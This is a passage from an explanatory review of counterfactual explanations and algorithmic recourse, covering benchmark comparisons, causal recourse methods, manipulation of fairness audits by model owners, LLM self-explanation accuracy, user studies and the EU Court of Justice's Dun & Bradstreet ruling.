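- Search in a compressed description of the data, which a network has learned from real cases, and translate the result back into ordinary features.
- Start from real people who got the wanted decision, and move towards them through regions where there are many other real cases.
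- Rule out impossible combinations, such as an 18-year-old with 15 years of work experience. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) does this and reports about as much diversity as DiCE on most data sets. The largest gap was on a data set where the rules left little room for alternatives.

Users can also limit which features may change. DiCE lets them fix a feature or give it a range, such as an income of at most 200,000. Karimi and colleagues distinguish such limits on what a person can do from limits on what is realistic. A file with a different birthplace may be realistic, but nobody can change their birthplace. An auditor looking for discrimination, however, should allow race and sex to change, because fixing them would hide the explanations that show the model uses them.

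### Comparing 27 methods

Researchers usually report four measures:

- Validity: the share of cases in which the new input really gets the wanted output.
- Sparsity: how many features change.
- Proximity: how far the new input is from the original.
- Plausibility: how close the new input is to real data, for example its average distance from the five nearest real cases.

A change that is small by these measures may still be very hard for a person to make.

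Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, used these measures to compare 27 methods on four data sets and four types of model. Each test used at most 50 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. No method was best at everything, as these results for a neural network that predicts credit defaults show:

| Method | Validity | Features changed (of 20) | Distance from original | Distance from real cases | Total time (seconds) |
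|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |

CFVAE searches in a compressed representation of the data. Its suggestions look the most like real applicants but are the furthest from the applicant who asked for the explanation. CoGS, which is meant to find explanations that survive small accidental changes, usually alters only one feature, but its results are less typical of real applicants.

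The distances seem to cover only the cases in which a method succeeded, which makes methods that fail on difficult cases look better than they are. Wachter and colleagues' method has the shortest distance in this table, but it found no counterfactual for 30 per cent of the applicants, who may have been the ones needing the largest changes.

Results also depended on the model. On data about reoffending, CFVAE worked for every case with a linear model but for only 38 per cent of cases with a neural network, and a method called LARR fell from 100 per cent to zero. Ahmed and colleagues rightly warn against testing new methods only on simple models.

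Some of their other conclusions don't match their tables. They write that Wachter and colleagues' method consistently takes less than a second, but with neural networks it took about 40 seconds on two of the data sets. They also suggest that methods that change few features often produce less plausible results. On the reoffending data with a linear model, however, Wachter and colleagues' method changed one feature and its results were 0.027 from real cases, while PROBE and ROAR changed all seven features and their results were 0.344 and 0.430 away.

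The benchmark confirms the trade-off between diversity and closeness to the original. In a separate test on German credit data, also with a neural network, DiCE's suggestions were on average 1.07 apart and 1.10 from the original. A method that picks from existing cases gave suggestions that were less diverse, at 0.26 apart, but closer to the original, at 0.23. It took about one second, while DiCE took more than seven minutes.

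An explanation can also stop working when a bank updates its model. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed to prevent this. They checked whether the explanations also worked on a second neural network trained on different credit data. Six of the methods produced an explanation that worked on both networks in between 34 and 76 per cent of cases. The seventh, LARR, did so in 100 per cent of cases, although it had failed completely on the reoffending data.

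These rankings are provisional because Ahmed and colleagues mostly used the settings from the original papers instead of tuning each method, and other settings could change the order. They also tried to reproduce the original results. For CFVAE, all 32 figures they compared were within 15 per cent of the published ones, but for the method that picks from existing cases, only 57 of 132 were.

### Models that hide easier changes

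Auditors sometimes use counterfactual explanations to check whether a model treats groups equally, by comparing how much the members of each group would have to change to get a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can defeat this check.

Researchers built models for which the search found that two groups needed changes of similar size to get a favourable prediction. When one group's inputs were slightly altered first, the search found changes 1.8 to 20 times smaller for that group. The largest effect was in a model that predicted violent crime in American communities. The average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. With the slight alteration, the distance for the others fell to 1.8. The model's accuracy was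 80.9 per cent, compared with 81.2 for an ordinary model, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

This is possible because the search can stop at a local minimum. The explanations the auditor saw were valid because they changed the model's output, but they gave the false impression that a much smaller change would not. A validity test can't detect this because it checks only the input that the search found.

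Slack and colleagues tested four methods that search by small steps, including DiCE and the one that uses prototypes, and found all four vulnerable on both data sets. Starting the search from a randomly altered input largely removed the advantage in one test, reducing it to a factor of 1.2, but that model was only 75.3 per cent accurate. Using fewer features or a smaller model also helped. The owner in these experiments knew which method the auditor would use, and it is unclear how well the trick would work otherwise.

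A more direct defence is to use a method that is guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues mention searches based on logical solvers that offer this guarantee, but Ahmed and colleagues note that such methods often become too slow for large models or data sets.

### The effect of a concept

Searching over inputs works best when the data is a table with a few meaningful columns. With text, researchers often want to know the effect of a concept, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and no single word corresponds to it. They often swap keywords, such as "terrible" for "great", and test whether the output changes. But one swap in one review doesn't show how much the concept affects the model's output in general.

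The causal concept effect is an average over many inputs:

effect = E[f(text) ∣ do(concept present)] − E[f(text) ∣ do(concept absent)].

Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it would give a different quantity. Suppose a model predicts a star rating using only comments about the service. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so the model might give an average of 4.2 stars to reviews that praise the food and 2.1 to those that criticise it. This difference of 2.1 stars doesn't measure how the model uses comments on food. If someone rewrote only those comments, the model's predictions wouldn't change, so the effect would be zero.

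Changing one concept and nothing else is difficult. For the CEBaB data set, people did this by hand, rewriting restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time. Comparing a model's outputs on the original and rewritten reviews gives a reference value for the concept's effect, which is rare in this field. Researchers can then use an explanation method to estimate the effect without using the rewritten reviews, and check how far the estimate is from the reference value.

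The accuracy of the reference depends on the quality of the rewriting. An editor who turns "the food was great" into "the food was disgusting" has changed both the opinion and its strength. As with the loan, the result describes the model's behavior, not what better food would do for a restaurant.

### Asking a language model about itself

A language model can produce a counterfactual explanation without a search if someone asks it what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these explanations are correct. In its example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, then says it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. A doctor can check this by giving the model the changed case in a new conversation.

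Mayne and colleagues used three simplified tasks: predicting whether a person's income exceeds 50,000 dollars, whether a house costs more than 1.5 million dollars, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on every input and find the closest one that changed its prediction. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

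When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid answers, but these changed the input more than necessary. On the income task, average validity was 97.14 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached 100 per cent on all three tasks, but on house prices its changes were larger than necessary by an average of 42 per cent of the greatest possible distance. When asked how a cheaper house could be worth more than 1.5 million dollars, it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. This changes the prediction but reveals almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies.

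The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would alter their predictions, and explained how they would measure it. Average validity on the income task fell to 36.30 per cent, because the models now made changes so small that their predictions usually stayed the same. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models found the true smallest change 14.9 per cent of the time, up from 2.9 per cent before. No model found it more than 32 per cent of the time on any task.

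Mayne and colleagues looked for reasons using several of the models:

- Inconsistent predictions weren't the main problem. They asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, and 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every one.
- Difficulty with distances could explain only some of the failures. Models without extended reasoning picked the closest of four options 58 to 72 per cent of the time, but reasoning models did so at least 98 per cent of the time and still gave poor counterfactuals.
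- In the 30 reasoning traces that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the changed input. It often wrote as if some other model would make the decision.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers only raised the validity of its counterfactuals on house prices from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training does little to teach this skill because it doesn't reward models for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

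The trade-off also appeared with other distance measures and with 20 versions of the request, although the researchers checked this on only one model and one task. All seven models are now well behind the strongest ones, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But within the study, more capable models did not do consistently better, so newer models may still have the problem. A model with tools could avoid it by running the changed input in a fresh conversation before answering. It would then be searching, like the other methods, instead of predicting its own behavior.

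## From a changed input to an action: theory and simulations of recourse

The refused loan applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in savings. A search over inputs shows that the bank would approve an applicant with the same savings and a salary of 100,000. This is true of the bank's rule, but it is poor advice because it overstates the raise the applicant needs. People in the example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the applicant's savings. With a salary of 85,000 and savings of 28,000, the applicant would score 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough for approval.

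The change advised here is larger than necessary, but such advice can also fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers using a model that predicts a better rice yield at a higher altitude if nothing else changes. But the temperature drops by about 1 °C for every 100 metres climbed, so after the move the model may predict no improvement.

### The cheapest action that works

Recourse means actions by which a person can turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest such action instead of the nearest input:

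minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x)).

Here x is the person's current features, h is the decision rule, and A is a set of interventions, such as do(S = 85,000). F⁻¹ recovers the person's background factors, and F_A reruns the equations under the intervention, as in the three-step procedure for counterfactuals. The person must also be able to carry out the action, and the resulting features must be realistic. As in the three-step procedure, the equations must be known and invertible, and there must be no hidden confounders.

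Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others. They also prove that the lowest-cost action never costs more than one taken from an explanation, since the search for it includes that action. The size of the difference depends on the measure of cost. They divide each change by the feature's range, which makes the raise of 10,000 about half as costly as adding 5,000 to savings. Dividing salary changes by 20,000 and savings changes by 10,000, as in one of the distances discussed earlier, would make the two costs equal.

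They also tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual explanation changed his age to 38. The easiest action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort than following the explanation. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, following the explanations took on average 39 per cent more effort than the easiest action with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. But the equations came from linear regressions on the same data, so these differences in effort are real only if the regressions correctly capture the causal relationships.

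The form of an action matters too. Suppose a relative gives the applicant 2,000 and the applicant keeps saving as before. A raise of 6,000 would then be enough, because it adds another 1,800 to savings. If the account were instead fixed at 27,000 whatever the salary, the applicant would need a raise of 15,000. Karimi and colleagues' method can handle both cases, but someone has to specify which one applies. It can also handle features, such as a credit score, that people can't change directly but that respond to other changes.

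### Two meanings of "if your savings had been 30,000"

An intervention that sets savings to 30,000 leaves the salary at 75,000. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises a different reading, in which the causal laws stay the same and the background factors differ. Savings of 30,000 must then result from those same laws. Someone with that amount might be much thriftier than the applicant on the same salary, with a background factor U of 7,500 instead of 2,500, or equally thrifty and earning 91,667. Many combinations in between are also possible.

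To choose one, we can look for the smallest change in the background factors, relative to how much each factor varies. With squared differences and the spreads in Karimi and colleagues' simulation, this gives a salary of about 90,600 and a U of about 2,800. Most of the change is in the salary because salaries vary far more than thrift does.

The backtracking reading is better for explaining what kind of applicant has 30,000 in savings. In the simulation, only about one in 700 people who earn 75,000 has that much, so the intervention produces a very unusual file. But backtracking is a poor guide to action, because an applicant who receives a gift of 5,000 doesn't also get a higher salary.

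*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) uses backtracking counterfactuals to generate explanations, changing only the background factors that could have helped bring about the stated condition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that a single formal definition can allow or forbid backtracking, depending on which variables one holds fixed.

### When nobody knows the equations

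In practice, nobody knows the true equations for how people earn and save. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that without these equations, recourse generally cannot be guaranteed, however much data there is, unless the action affects no other features.

The reason is again that neither the bank's records nor an experiment can confirm that thrifty people stay thrifty. Suppose each person's U changes sign when their salary rises above 80,000. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, the data would look the same, but with a salary of 85,000, the applicant would have only 25,500 − 2,500 = 23,000 in savings. Their score would still be 200,000.

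The paper offers two ways to find advice that will probably work. Both require the causal graph and assume no hidden confounders.

The first still assumes that each person's background factor is added to the rest of the equation, but it averages over many equations that fit the data. It recommends an action only if the average predicted score exceeds the threshold by a safety margin, which is larger when the predictions vary more.

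The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share all the features that the action can't affect. The loan example has no such features, so the group is everyone. The average person on 85,000 has 25,500 in savings and falls short of the threshold. The advice would be to earn 90,000, because the average person on that income has 27,000 in savings and just reaches it. This applicant would have to earn more under this advice because it doesn't take their thrift into account.

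Karimi and colleagues tested these methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. They wrote the true equations themselves, so they could check whether the advice would work. These are the results for a logistic regression that decides on loans, with costs relative to the range of each feature:

| How the method predicts the effects of an action | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
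| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| One linear equation per feature | 19% | 15.4% |
| One flexible equation per feature | 41% | 15.6% |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

The two methods that rely on a single set of equations recommend changes that only just reach the threshold, so even a small error can make their advice fail. The other two include a safety margin, and a simple fixed margin might have made some of the less demanding advice work. The linear method also did much better, at 94 per cent, when a different type of model made the decisions.

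### When several graphs fit the data

The causal graph may also be uncertain. If savings affected salary and not the reverse, a raise to 85,000 would add nothing to the applicant's savings, and the bank would refuse again. Adding 5,000 to savings would work under either graph.

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for such actions in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. One of their methods finds the least-effort action that works under every graph in a Markov equivalent set. The other requires the action to work under only a chosen share of those graphs. For each graph, they average over many possible equations, as in the earlier work.

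In their hardest test, 20 variables formed a chain and 20 graphs were possible. They simulated 1,000 people with unfavourable decisions:

| | Must work under all 20 graphs | Must work under at least 16 |
|---|---|---|
| People who received a recommendation | 341 | 436 |
| Recommendations that worked | 251 | 184 |

More people received advice under the looser rule, but fewer succeeded, because the rule allows an action to fail under four of the graphs, and the true graph can be one of those four. All 436 recommendations passed a second check with fresh samples from the fitted models, yet 252 of them failed under the true equations. Passing a check against the models that produced the advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice will work.

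The looser rule did better in a simulation of loans in which people couldn't add to their savings directly. With eight possible graphs, the strict method found advice for 19 of 1,000 applicants. When an action had to work under only half the graphs, 202 applicants received advice, and more of them succeeded. In both studies the candidate graphs always included the true one, but a bank could not be sure that its own candidates did.

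### The second application

The discussion so far has assumed that each person's background factors stay the same between the first decision and the second. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The student's ability stays the same, but sleep and stress may change.

In their model, the score is

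T = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where X is 1 if the student attended office hours and 0 otherwise, and the pass mark is 1. The three background factors vary independently, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Consider a student who skipped office hours and scored 0. If nothing else changed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, and the student would be certain to pass. If sleep and stress are drawn afresh, the chance is only 50 per cent. The same model gives a student who scored −1 a 36 per cent chance of passing after office hours, although with fixed background factors that student would certainly fail again.

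Plečko and colleagues show that past records are still useful if the factors that change follow the same distribution as before. This condition would fail if, for example, students were generally more stressed at a retake. When it holds, the records show how scores would be distributed after the action, but not how closely a person's second result would follow their first. The researchers measure this link with a number, τ. If τ is 1, everyone keeps the same rank among people in comparable circumstances, and if it is 0, the earlier rank gives no information about the later one.

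The loan applicant saves more than about 84 per cent of people on the same salary. With τ = 1, they would keep that rank on a salary of 85,000 and save 28,000. With τ = 0, they could end up anywhere in the distribution of savings at that salary, which has an average of 25,500. Methods based on an individual give the first answer, methods based on a group of similar people give the second, and the truth is probably somewhere between them.

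Estimating τ requires data on the same people before and after they act. Plečko and colleagues had only one real record for each of 10,459 applicants for home equity loans, so they fitted a causal model to part of these data and simulated what would happen after the recommended changes. In one version of the simulation, people's ranks before and after the changes followed the assumed pattern, with τ = 2/3, while in the other everyone's rank rose.

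They ran a statistical test 100 times on each version, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs each time. The test rarely rejected the assumed pattern when it was correct and usually rejected it when it was not. This is good evidence that the test can detect such a violation, but it doesn't show how much the background factors of real borrowers change.

### Better decisions or better outcomes

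An action can change a model's decision without changing the condition the model is meant to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be let in but is just as infectious. An employer's model might predict programming skill from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An applicant could get the job by making many trivial changes to their code.

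König and colleagues call a favourable decision acceptance and a favourable change in the true outcome improvement. Karimi and colleagues' methods aim for acceptance. König and colleagues instead minimise the cost of an action a subject to

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action ∣ do(a), the person's features) ≥ a chosen level,

where Y = 1 means that the person really is healthy or skilled. This limits the advice to causes of Y, such as vaccination or work experience. It also requires more causal knowledge, because the model of the world now has to include the outcome.

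A person who improves also needs the decision-maker to recognise it. König and colleagues show how to build predictors whose average score after the action equals γ. If such a predictor accepts people who score above a threshold t, then the probability of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t).

People the model accepts score at most 1 and people it refuses score at most t, so the average score can reach γ only if the model accepts enough of them. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, it must accept at least 90 per cent.

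König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated data sets, two of them modelled on real settings, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Where gaming the model was possible and easy, methods designed to get people accepted improved almost nobody's true outcome. In the hiring example, those methods recommended only more activity on GitHub, whereas the new method recommended a degree or more experience, which takes the applicant much more effort. But when they trained other models with similar accuracy on the same data, those models usually rejected people who had followed the easier advice and still accepted nearly all of those who had really improved.

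König and colleagues argue that improvement is therefore better for both sides. An employer who promises to honour advice that doesn't improve skill is committing to wrong decisions, and an applicant who follows such advice without a promise may waste the effort. They accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose, and they recommend ordinary counterfactual explanations for people who want to contest a decision. For example, someone refused entry because of their country of origin needs to know that the model used that information, not that a vaccination would help.

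### Gaming and retraining

If many people follow the same advice, the data change, and a bank that retrains its model may end up with different rules. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models this cycle. One of its examples is a person who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score without becoming any better at repaying loans.

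In their model, the bank predicts a score with a weighted sum of features. Each person makes the change that raises this prediction the most, minus its cost. A causal graph determines how the change affects their other features and their true score. The bank then retrains on the new data, people respond to the new weights, and so on. The researchers look for a stable model, which retraining would leave as it is. They prove that repeated retraining gets close to one if

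κ < γ / (βΛ).

Here κ measures how strongly people respond, while γ and β describe the shape of the bank's loss function (this γ is unrelated to König and colleagues' γ). Λ is larger when changes are easy to make and have large effects on other features or on the true score.

Avasarala and colleagues tried this on simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. With the loan data, full retraining converged for small values of κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. With the Taiwanese data, it always converged within a few rounds. The more strongly people responded, the more a stable model outperformed one trained only on the original data. However, the theorem guarantees convergence in these examples only for values of κ below about 0.00000001, so it explains very little of these results.

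The responses were simulated even for the Taiwanese clients, and the "true" scores came from a logistic regression. The formula for the best response doesn't depend on a person's features, so everyone gets the same recommended change. Real advice would differ between a person just short of the threshold and one far below it, and people might respond differently.

### Who has to do more

A decision rule can treat groups equally by common measures and still require refused people in one group to change more to be approved. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes two groups with the same average income but standard deviations of 1 and 2. A credit card company approves everyone above the average, and this rule perfectly predicts who should get a card. It refuses half of each group, but if incomes follow a normal distribution, refused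 people are on average 0.8 below the threshold in the first group and 1.6 below it in the second.

Distance to the threshold can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose two applicants each earn 75,000 and have 25,000 in savings, but the first belongs to a group that saves 30 per cent of any raise and the second to a group that saves only 10 per cent, because more of its members support relatives. The first applicant needs a raise of 10,000 and the second needs about 16,700. von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore compare the average effort each group needs for the easiest action that is sufficient once its effects on other features are counted. They also propose a stricter test, which compares the effort each person needs with what they would have needed had they belonged to another group.

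They prove that fair predictions don't guarantee fair recourse, and that fair recourse doesn't guarantee fair predictions. This holds even for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. In a case study of census data on income, they found unequal costs by both of their measures. They suggest that policies such as subsidies or tax breaks may sometimes work better than changing the decision rule. All these comparisons depend on the causal model and on how one measures cost.

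People also differ in which changes they can make. Someone who cares for a child may be unable to work more hours, even if most people can. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, let each person rule out some changes and rate the difficulty of others. In experiments on synthetic and real data sets, ruling out changes often made it harder to find advice that worked and led to a realistic profile. It also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult recourse was, which did not appear when the method allowed everyone the same changes.

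### What a field trial would have to measure

No real applicants followed the advice and reapplied in any of these experiments. A trial would have to compare people who receive advice with similar people who don't, preferably by assigning the advice at random. In the exam example, half the students who scored 0 would pass the retake after attending office hours, but 29 per cent would pass without attending. Counting only the successes of those who attended would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect.

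For both groups, the researchers would need to record:

- whether people made the recommended changes, and how much time and money these took;
- all the features the model uses, before and after, to check predictions such as the extra 3,000 in savings after a raise of 10,000;
- the decision on the new application, and whether the model had changed in the meantime;
- the true outcome, such as whether people repaid their loans.

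The last is the hardest to measure, because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants in both groups regardless of their scores.

People who follow advice may also differ from those who ignore it. Plečko and colleagues' methods can correct for this if the difference depends only on recorded features, but not if it depends on something unrecorded, such as motivation. Only people who were refused need recourse, so before-and-after data about them can't be treated as a sample of all applicants.

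## Studies with users and a court ruling on counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is useful only if people understand it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review which found that only 21 per cent of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included tests with users.

Some researchers ask whether people like an explanation, and others test whether it helps people predict the model or make better choices. A few check whether people mistake an explanation of the model for a fact about causes in the world. In most of the studies below, researchers recruited people online and gave them invented cases rather than decisions about their own lives.

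### Predicting the model

Warren and colleagues told 127 people about an app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five features: units drunk, weight, duration of drinking, sex, and whether the person has a full stomach. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's result after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and a control group saw only the result. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

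Over both rounds, the counterfactual group agreed with the app 63.6 per cent of the time, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the control group 59.0 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. That is about two more correct answers in 40, on a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The counterfactual group was more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but not significantly more than the control group.

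The counterfactual explanations also contained more information. Someone who learns that John would have been under the limit on 3 units knows roughly where the limit lies for him, while "because he drank 5 units" only repeats what is already in the file. The small gain may therefore come from the extra number rather than the counterfactual form.

Whichever explanation they read, participants improved between the two rounds on cases about sex and stomach fullness, but not on cases about weight, duration or units. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature, since sex had two values in their materials and duration had 60. Advice about salary and savings involves features that, like duration, have many possible values.

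Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched the content of counterfactual and causal explanations more closely, using the alcohol app and a fictional app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. For the alcohol app, a counterfactual explanation was that someone would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and a causal one was that she was under it because she drank little. The 177 people in the first experiment found the counterfactual explanations more helpful, but those who read them predicted the apps' verdicts on new cases no better than those who read causal ones. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind improved people's predictions.

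Participants correctly predicted 66 per cent of the alcohol app's verdicts and 56 per cent of the chemical app's. Another experiment, with 184 new participants, suggests a reason for the gap. Celar and Byrne reversed every verdict, so that the alcohol app was always wrong. Even after seeing 16 wrong verdicts, people still tended to predict the correct one, and they matched the alcohol app only 42 per cent of the time. A prediction test on a familiar subject therefore partly measures what people already know. They had no such knowledge to draw on with the reversed chemical app, and they scored 52 per cent, close to guessing.

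Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, also found little sign that people learn to predict a model. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model that used ten features. One group saw no explanations, and another saw an importance score for each feature. A third saw a single counterfactual input that would lower the predicted price by 50,000, and a fourth saw a range of such values for each feature. After 20 houses, participants guessed the model's prediction for 20 more before seeing it. No group did significantly better than the others.

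### Making better choices

The strongest results in favour of counterfactual explanations come from *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), a study in which people played a game where they fed a group of aliens by choosing amounts of five plants. A model trained on artificial data decided how much the group grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw their past choices, and half of them also saw similar choices that would have had better results.

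In the first experiment, with 39 players, those who saw counterfactual explanations learned to make the group grow. Everyone in the control group had two aliens after 12 rounds, the lowest number the game allows. Players who saw the explanations could have improved just by copying the suggested meals, but they also learned something about the rule. When asked which of the five plants mattered, they classified 3.0 correctly on average, compared with 1.9 in the control group. They also rated the feedback as much more usable. A second experiment with 43 people and a simpler rule confirmed the improvement in the game.

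The direction of the explanation matters too. *For Better or Worse* (2023) describes a test with 158 players of the same game. Players who were shown "upward" alternatives, which would have had better results, did best. Those who saw only worse alternatives did not do significantly better than those who saw none. The groups' ratings of their experience didn't differ significantly, so players' opinions alone would not have revealed the effect.

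The explanations people prefer can also differ from the ones that help them most. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), players did better with the closest counterfactuals than with more plausible ones, although they were no better at saying which plants mattered. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that closeness is a poor guide to which explanations people prefer, while a model designed to predict their preferences was right 84 per cent of the time. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a bank that chose the most popular explanations might not choose the ones that teach people most.

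Celar and Byrne used a less artificial setting, asking 173 people to imagine that the details on the screen were their own and to say whether they would drive or handle the chemical. These decisions matched the apps' verdicts slightly more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. Counterfactual explanations led to more matches in eight of the 16 cases, and causal ones in six. Explanations of either type seemed to help most when they mentioned the bad outcome, such as being over the limit. When the apps were always wrong, the type of explanation made no difference.

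In a study by Röber and colleagues, participants estimated prices better when they saw ranges than when they saw no explanation. The improvement with single counterfactuals was not quite significant (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they conclude that ranges are clearly superior. Two methods can work about equally well even if one result falls just inside the usual significance threshold and the other just outside it.

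People who had seen ranges were also more likely to let the model estimate a price for them, although this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Röber and colleagues treat this reliance as a sign of trust. Relying on the model was generally sensible, because people made larger errors on their own. But the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether explanations help people notice when a model is unreliable.

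### Mistaking the model for the world

In the alien game, the model decides what happens to the aliens, so a correct explanation of the model is also correct about the game. A model that predicts salaries doesn't decide what anyone earns, so a correct explanation of its predictions may be wrong about what affects salaries. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people distinguish what changes a model's prediction from what changes the real outcome.

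Researchers asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including a master's degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read an explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

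Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with the factor to earn more and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations made people more willing to recommend the factors but did not significantly change how strongly they expected the factors to go with higher pay. People therefore seem to have treated the explanations as evidence about causes, not just about correlations. The explanations had no significant effect for the degree or for working in a particular sector, which people already tended to recommend.

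A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect and a partial remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Their recommendations were no stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

Tešić and Hahn wrote the explanations themselves, and some were odder than a real system would likely produce. They also inferred causal beliefs from recommendations. Still, theirs is the only one of these experiments that directly tested whether people confuse the model with the world. The table compares what the main studies measured, using Röber and colleagues' results for single counterfactuals and Celar and Byrne's for apps that were correct.

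| Study | Compared with | Liking | Predicting the model | Making choices | False causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | No explanation | No clear difference | Slightly better | Not measured | Not measured |
| Celar and Byrne | Causal explanation | Higher in one of two experiments | No clear difference | Slightly closer to the app | Not measured |
| Kuhl and colleagues | No explanation | Higher | Knew more about which plants mattered | Better | Not measured |
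| Röber and colleagues | No explanation | Not measured | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not measured |
| Tešić and Hahn | Prediction alone | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Stronger |

### What a court accepted

What an organisation must tell people about an automated decision is a separate, legal question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues had this regulation in mind when they proposed their search method in 2017. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right to this information on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

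A mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce its decision. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the firm to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the answer.

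The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the firm used, and the firm must provide it even if the system is complicated.

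The judgment then comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. It says the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment leaves that decision to the national court and doesn't require such an explanation. It interprets the regulation's wording, context and purpose, and provides no evidence that people understand counterfactual explanations.

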